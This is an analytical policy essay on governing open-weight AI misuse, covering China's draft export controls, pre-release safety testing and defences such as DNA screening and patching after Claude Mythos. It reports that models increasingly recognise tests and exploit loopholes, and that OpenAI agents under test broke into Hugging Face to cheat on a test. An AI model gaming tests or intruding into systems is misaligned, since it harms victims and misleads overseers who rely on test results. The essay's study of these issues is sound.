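News reports differ on whether the draft restricts only models trained on "important data", a category in Chinese law for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the restriction as covering models that are trained on such data and also have two trillion weights or a top-ten ranking. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report, describes size or world-leading ability as enough.

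If both conditions applied, a developer could train a three-trillion-weight model on public web pages and export it without asking anyone for permission.

The ministry's question-and-answer statement does not make clear whether the use of important data is a separate reason for control, but two law firms' accounts of the draft's annex do. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat it as one, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists it apart from the tests of compute, size and rank. A model of any size therefore needs a licence if it was trained on important data and is offered as a service, as does a model with two trillion weights regardless of its training data. If the training used "core data", a more sensitive category, the draft forbids export altogether.

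The important-data entry has two exceptions of its own. The first applies if the data is lawfully available to the public. The second applies if the developer takes the necessary security measures and the important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, does not substantially improve research ability in the field concerned, and cannot be reproduced from the model's answers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these exceptions do not exempt a model from the separate tests of compute, size and rank. The Associated Press's reading therefore appears to be the better one.

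### Automatic licences for open release

The draft seems less of a barrier to the next Kimi K3 than its thresholds suggest. According to the ministry's statement, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces in full, companies that release AI technology as open source would get automatic licences and other conveniences that would let most exports go ahead as soon as the company reports them. The controls would not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers.

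How a company sends the same model abroad would make a large difference:

| What the Chinese developer does with a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreigners through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | No export licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Gives the weights to one foreign customer | Licence |
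| Publishes the weights for anyone | Licence, automatic under the proposal |

The ministry reasons that a foreigner who uses a model through an API gets answers but not the technology. By the same reasoning, publishing the weights should be strictly controlled, since it gives everyone the technology. Yet a company that wants to give weights to a single hospital in Brazil could face closer examination than one that posts them online for anyone, including hackers, to download. The January 2025 American rule had the same inconsistency. Both governments wanted to control transfers to rivals while keeping the benefits of open models, and China has gained users and influence by giving its models away.

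It now looks less likely that foreigners will be able to use a successor to K3 only on Chinese servers, at least if the ministry keeps its promise. But "automatic" describes present policy, and the licence requirement would remain. A later minister who wanted to stop a particular release would already have the legal power, the form and the list of models.

According to Akin, the conveniences also apply only to technology that needs a licence, not to technology the draft bans. The banned list includes AI systems that write malicious code, change it to avoid detection and can attack essential infrastructure, defence or government networks. The ministry says such systems could cause harm if "non-state actors" obtained them. A general-purpose model that does this well enough might fall under the ban, in which case its developer could not publish it. It is unclear how officials would tell such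 a model from an ordinary one that is good at programming.

### The DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations

Part of the policy is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, and they must keep doing so until the revised catalogue takes effect. They decide for themselves whether a planned export is covered. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration system, and suggests that the ministry wants better information before it settles the rules.

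Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this an approval. The Chinese wording reported in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* is weaker. According to it, the two companies had gone through the registration formalities and then completed their open release and licensing of overseas users.

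Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration differs from a licence. Nothing in the announcement suggests that officials tested either company's models for dangerous abilities. The case shows that the system can be quick and that companies treat open release as something to register. The ministry has not publicly refused a model, so it is unclear how it would handle one it disliked.

The draft may also have encouraged some companies to hurry their releases. The final rules will not cover weights published before they take effect, so ChinaTalk sees a reason to publish large models early. Governments normally warn companies before imposing a control, and this is good practice, but here any model released before the deadline is permanently out of regulators' reach.

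The consultation closed on 15 November with no final catalogue. Akin's analysis, published five days later, treats both the list of technologies and the range of activities that companies must register as unsettled. Ding and Anderson report that in early November an official at China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Those standards could include a test of whether a model is safe to publish, which the export draft lacks, but they could also deal with something else.

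### What developers are choosing

Some Chinese developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. All three companies had been among the leading suppliers of open models.

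The simplest explanation is that the companies were responding to the government's proposal to ban exports of AI hacking tools. They had some warning, because the ministry had been consulting AI companies about possible controls since at least July, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). But fear of the ban cannot be the only reason. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach the point where they could do real harm. Alibaba also has a commercial motive, because customers who cannot download its best model have to pay for access to it, and the draft exempts hosted access.

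It is too early to tell how well the reductions work. Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of Hy4 or K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing hacking material from the training data is cheap and fairly effective but cannot remove all the risk. His view of its effectiveness seems optimistic, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. I would want to see what a tampered version of either model can do before giving the companies much credit.

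Withholding the weights, as Alibaba did, is a much more reliable safeguard, because the developer keeps all the controls that come with hosting the model. It is also the easiest safeguard to reverse, since the developer could put the weights online in an afternoon after a change of strategy, a fall in market share or the appointment of a new chief executive.

Developers can quickly change their position on open release, as Meta did. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that open models would be safer and better for the world than closed ones. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. Meta could then release some models and withhold others, based on its own view of the risks and its business interests. Outsiders can rarely tell whether risk or business interests decided a particular case, and the company can drop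 a policy of careful release whenever it wants.

### Compulsory testing and the companies that can afford it

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants governments to make testing compulsory for all capable models. Open and closed models would face the same requirement, so a developer could not avoid it by publishing the weights. The proposal is particularly attractive for open-weight models because it requires a check before release but still allows any model that passes to be released openly.

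Anthropic would benefit if the rule slowed down companies that give away what it sells. Supporters of open models also fear that testing would entrench the largest companies, even if nobody intended it. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million. If thorough testing cost $2 million, which is a guess, it would add more than a third to that cost, but only 2 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run. A realistic test of fine-tuning is not cheap, since OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million of compute.

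A government could remove much of this burden by paying for the tests, or by starting with a few cheap ones and reserving the expensive ones for models that do worryingly well. Most university models would need only the cheap tests. The delay would be harder to remove. If models improve every few months, a company that waits three months for an official tester loses a large part of its product's useful life. A large company can wait more easily because it has other products to sell. A fixed deadline for the testers would help, but it would also tempt them to approve a model they hadn't finished examining.

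### How much testers can foresee

Testing also has to work. Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Even if a model does neither, a limited test can mislead. If K3's true success rate in the simulated network attack is the one in ten that its evaluators observed, a test of only five attempts would have had a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of showing no complete attack.

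If a model fails all ten of its attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Each attempt is a long job, so the computing bill grows quickly. Even then, the result would apply only to the model with the tools that existed on the day of the test.

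Opponents fairly object that no official can certify a model as safe forever, but that uncertainty is worse when a developer publishes without testing. Because nobody can undo a publication, testers have reason to keep a wide safety margin for the few abilities that could be used to kill large numbers of people. They have no such reason for phishing, where publication adds little risk, and a regulator that applied the same caution to every possible misuse would approve almost nothing.

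Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. A developer could catch some of these by hosting each new model for several months before publishing its weights. The developer would find misuse in its logs that no tester had imagined, and could still decide not to publish the weights.

### Conditions on market access

The hardest objection is that an American law requiring tests before publication would not bind foreign developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which publish some of the best open-weight models. If only American companies obeyed, people who wanted an untested model could download a Chinese one, and American developers would lose users to their least careful competitors.

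A government can still decide what foreign companies sell within its borders. It could ban companies from hosting or building products on any highly capable model that had not passed the required tests before release. EU law already imposes duties on models on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The rule would have to cover domestic models too, or other countries would reasonably see it as trade protection.

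Such a condition can have some influence on Chinese developers because they want foreign customers. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai offers its models through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, and Moonshot needs other companies' servers to reach people who can't run K3 themselves. A developer that expected to lose the American and European markets would have a good reason to submit its next model for testing. It could do so without revealing much to a foreign government if both sides accepted an independent tester.

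The pressure works only before publication, though. Suppose Moonshot ignored the rule and published a model that later proved dangerous. Banning the model from American clouds would take it away from law-abiding businesses, but a hacking group could keep using its own copy. The ban would punish Moonshot and perhaps make it more careful next time. It would have less effect on a developer that has no foreign sales, has a government willing to cover its losses, or publishes small models that users run without a host.

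China could do much more, because it can stop its developers before they publish. Its draft already requires a licence for the largest models but grants it automatically for open release, so the ministry would only need to make that licence conditional on passing a safety test. China may have its own reasons to do so, since a hacker can use a Chinese model to attack Chinese hospitals and power stations as easily as American ones. The draft appeared while the Chinese and American governments were making progress in talks on AI safety and on a system for warning each other about incidents, according to Boston 25 News. If each government tested its own developers' models by roughly similar standards, the arrangement would cover most of the strongest open-weight models, although a developer in France or the Gulf could still publish outside it.

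At present neither government requires such a test. The second half of the sixth premise is therefore right about where control would be most effective, but governments have mostly declined to use that power. Even strict licensing would give regulators only part of the control that a hosting company has. They could keep a dangerous model from becoming public, but once they had approved a model, they could not see who was using it or withdraw it from those users.

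## Regulating harmful uses and preparing defences instead

The argument for moving upstream has six premises, all about control over models. Even if all six were true, the conclusion would also require that only control over models can prevent the harm, which seems doubtful. A poisoner needs poison as well as instructions, and a burglar with a plan still has to get into the building. Governments could instead punish the crime, restrict its materials or protect its targets.

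### The rival argument

This alternative has premises of its own:

1. Dangerous abilities will spread sooner or later, whatever governments do about training and release.
2. Doing harm takes something besides a model, such as DNA, an unpatched computer or an audience, and somebody can protect or withhold it.
3. Defenders have enough time to do this before the ability spreads.
4. People can repair or bear the harm that still gets through.

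Therefore, governments should concentrate on harmful acts and on defences.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) defends much of this argument. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that advanced models could help terrorists hack a power grid or make a biological weapon, but she doubts that governments can keep such abilities from spreading for long. The most advanced models get more expensive to train every year, so a government that wants to follow the frontier has only a few companies to watch. But any particular ability gets cheaper once somebody has achieved it. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

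Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch only a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with frontier models an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into power companies' networks in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in June. The companies have five months to strengthen their networks, and they can use the closed model to look for weaknesses. Much of the preparation doesn't involve AI. Toner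 also suggests training the people who run critical infrastructure, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks of disease.

Testers can lengthen the buffer by forecasting a dangerous ability before any model has it, and developers can lengthen it by delaying open release. Toner therefore welcomes some upstream control. She objects to trying to hold an ability back forever, but values the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private while open equivalents follow later.

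The two conclusions are therefore less opposed than they look. If the first developer to reach a dangerous ability published the model's weights that day, defenders would have no head start except what forecasts had given them. The plan to adapt depends on developers' restraint before release and on tests that show defenders what to prepare for.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to sort the possible preparations. They trace harm through five stages. Someone develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Rules about training and release intervene in the first two stages. Adaptation takes those as given and intervenes in the other three:

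- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use more difficult or more costly for the person who attempts it.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after it succeeds.

In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer and then sells the stolen files to a foreign government. To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company could train staff to recognise phishing and let very few people open sensitive files. As a remedy, it could keep some false designs on its servers, so that the foreign government can't be sure which are real. These measures would work just as well if a person wrote the emails.

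### Controls that work whatever the model

The same is true of most controls on harmful uses and their targets.

| Control | What it protects or restricts | Does anyone need to know which model was involved? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Physical material | No | Suppliers that don't screen |
| Software hardening | The target | No | Old systems that nobody updates |
| Platform rules | The spread of harmful content | No | Private and encrypted channels |
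| Criminal law | The offender | No, though it may help as evidence | Offenders whom police can't identify or reach |
| Duties on businesses that deploy altered models | A product or service | The business does, but its victims don't | Users who are not running a business |

**DNA screening.** Laboratories often order long pieces of DNA from specialist companies. A company can compare each order with genes from dangerous viruses and bacteria, and with genes for toxins. If it finds a match, it can ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for before sending it. The check works the same way whether the customer found the sequence with Kimi K3 or in a journal.

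A customer can get round DNA screening by using a supplier that doesn't screen, splitting an order among several companies or buying a benchtop machine that makes DNA. AI tools can also redesign a protein so that its gene no longer closely resembles the original. Compulsory screening would remove the easiest of these routes, provided other countries required it too.

**Software hardening.** A company can require a second proof of identity at login, choose safer default settings and keep detailed logs. These measures help even when a patch is late. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, also recommends planting fake accounts, passwords and servers, because AI agents can't easily tell them from real ones. Any use of a fake password is a strong sign of an intruder.

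The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of a real person without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim doesn't have to find out which model made the image.

The threat of punishment deters only people who expect to be caught, which excludes many hackers abroad. It also works badly when nobody intended the intrusion, because hacking offences usually require intent. In July, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

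**Duties on businesses.** Under the EU's one-third rule, a business that fine-tunes an open-weight model almost never becomes the model's legal provider, but it can still be responsible for the product it builds. *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, gives the example of a recruitment service that uses a Chinese open-weight model to read applications, an American hosted model to assess some of them and a European model to check the rankings. The service may count as the provider of the whole system, and the employer that uses it as the "deployer". Draft guidelines from the European Commission would treat such a combination as a single system when deciding whether it is high-risk, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among several models. OpenMined notes that the draft does not settle how to divide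 responsibility between the service and the developers of the three models.

A duty to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning would make particular sense for these businesses. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and the business knows what it changed and can withdraw its product. Someone harmed by the product could then sue an identifiable company without having to trace the model back to its original developer, such as Moonshot or Alibaba. Neither the testing duty nor the risk of a lawsuit would deter a criminal gang with a private copy of a model.

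### Patching software after Claude Mythos

The third premise, about time, has had a real test in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic began letting about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could get a comparable model. Within about a month, they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

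One flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Mythos wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Somebody first has to reproduce a flaw like this, judge how serious it is and check that no fix exists. The software's maintainers then have to write a patch, device makers have to include it in an update, and owners have to install the update. Until then, the patch can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

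Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. Researchers then conventionally wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. The two steps together take about two months. If open-weight models are at least four months behind Mythos, defenders have another two months to check and report a flaw, which seems manageable.

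The number of flaws is the problem. By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without outside review. Even if the firms did all their reviewing in the seven months after April, they reviewed only about 900 a month. At that rate, the remaining 28,000 or so would take them another two and a half years.

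Maintainers are another bottleneck. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to them, and they had patched 629, or about one in eight. That proportion will rise, because some of the reports were only days old. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Even after a flaw is patched, it is still dangerous on every device whose owner hasn't installed the update.

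The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds the low number of patches suspicious and complains that Anthropic doesn't publish enough detail for outsiders to check its figures. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, defenders have even less time, because attackers can already get tools that find many of the same flaws.

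Companies repair their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Business customers used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks, and they did not have to persuade volunteers to make the fixes.

Programmers could also remove a whole class of flaws at once. Many of the flaws on Anthropic's published list are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Rewriting old programs in such a language would protect them against future models, but rewriting a large program takes years.

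### Whether a few months are enough

The time to prepare defences before open-weight models catch up may also be shrinking. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier on cyber tasks through most of 2025, but only four to seven months behind in its latest tests. UK AISI warns that these figures don't predict how soon an open model will match Mythos. That could take longer because Mythos made an unusually large jump.

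Other tests suggest that restricting OpenAI's Daybreak model to trusted partners may give defenders only a small advantage on network hacking tasks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed an average of 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated network attacks run by the testing company Vals, while Daybreak completed 81 per cent. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in tokens, and this low price helps defenders as well as attackers.

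In October 2026, so many critical flaws became public at once that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) sees the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now trying to patch the internet. He also expects the surge in flaws to last a long time. Both points seem right, and they suggest that defenders are adapting but will not finish within one buffer.

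A few months is therefore enough time for a browser maker that can update its users automatically, but not for a small volunteer project with hundreds of reports waiting. It is far too little for a hospital scanner or a water pump whose software nobody has updated for ten years. Each extra month before an open release is valuable for those systems.

### The Hugging Face breach

Defenders also need models that will help them. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is Hugging Face's own account of the July breach. The intruder uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. This let the intruder run its own code on a server, steal credentials and move through several internal systems over a weekend. The language model that Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts helped reveal the attack.

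The company then had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine. When filters on hosted models blocked the logs, it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code, according to a later timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

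Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials before it knew whether the intruder had used a hosted or an open-weight model. OpenAI later confirmed that its models had broken in to find information they could use to cheat on a test.

The case shows that filters on hosted models can block legitimate defenders when they urgently need help, and that an open-weight model can do the work instead. It can't show how often this happens, or whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

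Vetted access to hosted models could solve part of the problem. OpenMined points out that the models were capable of the analysis, but their providers could not verify that the request came from the victim. OpenMined is promoting its own technology for such checks. By May, Anthropic had started a programme that lifts some safeguards for security professionals it has verified. Vectra AI, a security company, reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a similar programme after the breach. But vetted defenders still have to send sensitive logs to another company. Defenders therefore have a strong case for access to capable models, and a somewhat weaker case for access to open weights in particular.

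### Slow institutions and costs for the targets

Attackers may adapt faster than the institutions that are supposed to stop them. A hacking group can download a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a budget, a contractor and a night when it can switch off its systems to update its defences. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. Toner admits that a new technique could suddenly make public models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to prepare.

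But some defences don't need updating for each new model. A second proof of identity at login protects against a stolen password no matter how the thief got it. Defenders can also use AI to react faster. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes training models on normal activity so that they can detect departures from it in real time, much as Hugging Face's alert system did. This is a good option for an organisation with a security team, but it doesn't help the hospital install its patches.

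It also seems unfair that the burden falls on the targets. A developer that publishes a model gains users and publicity, while volunteers work through the bug reports and women ask websites to take down fake pictures of them. A government could fund patching through taxes or charge developers for it, although the US government would struggle to collect money from a Chinese developer such as Moonshot.

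Upstream control also takes a lot of resources and effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that enforcing limits on nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although these weapons are easier to control because they depend on a scarce physical material. This is a fair warning about the total burden, but it doesn't address the complaint about who bears it.

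### Which harms can wait for later controls

The case for regulating harmful uses and preparing defences is strongest for fraud. Banks can delay a suspicious payment, sometimes reverse it, and compensate the customer if the money is lost. One bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Filters that catch 95 per cent of attempts would be a great success, and publishing a model's weights adds little to the risk of fraud.

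This approach is only partly suited to cyberattacks. Patches, backups and recovery plans can prevent or limit most of the damage, but they all take time. That is a good reason to test capable models before release and to delay publishing those that do well at hacking.

Remedies help victims of fake sexual images much less, because deleting a picture doesn't undo the humiliation or remove private copies. But acting before a model's release would not help them much now either, since the models that make these images are already on people's computers. Platform rules and criminal law are the best tools left, though inadequate.

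The case for acting before release is strongest for biological weapons. Screening DNA orders might well prevent more attacks than any rule about models, but the argument for relying on such measures instead assumes that harm can be remedied afterwards. Nobody can remedy the deaths in an epidemic, and the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that screening stops 95 per cent of attempts and 20 groups make one independent attempt each. The chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If testing before release kept the most helpful models away from half of those groups, and that half gave up, the chance would fall to 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A government would therefore want both controls, though even both might not be enough.
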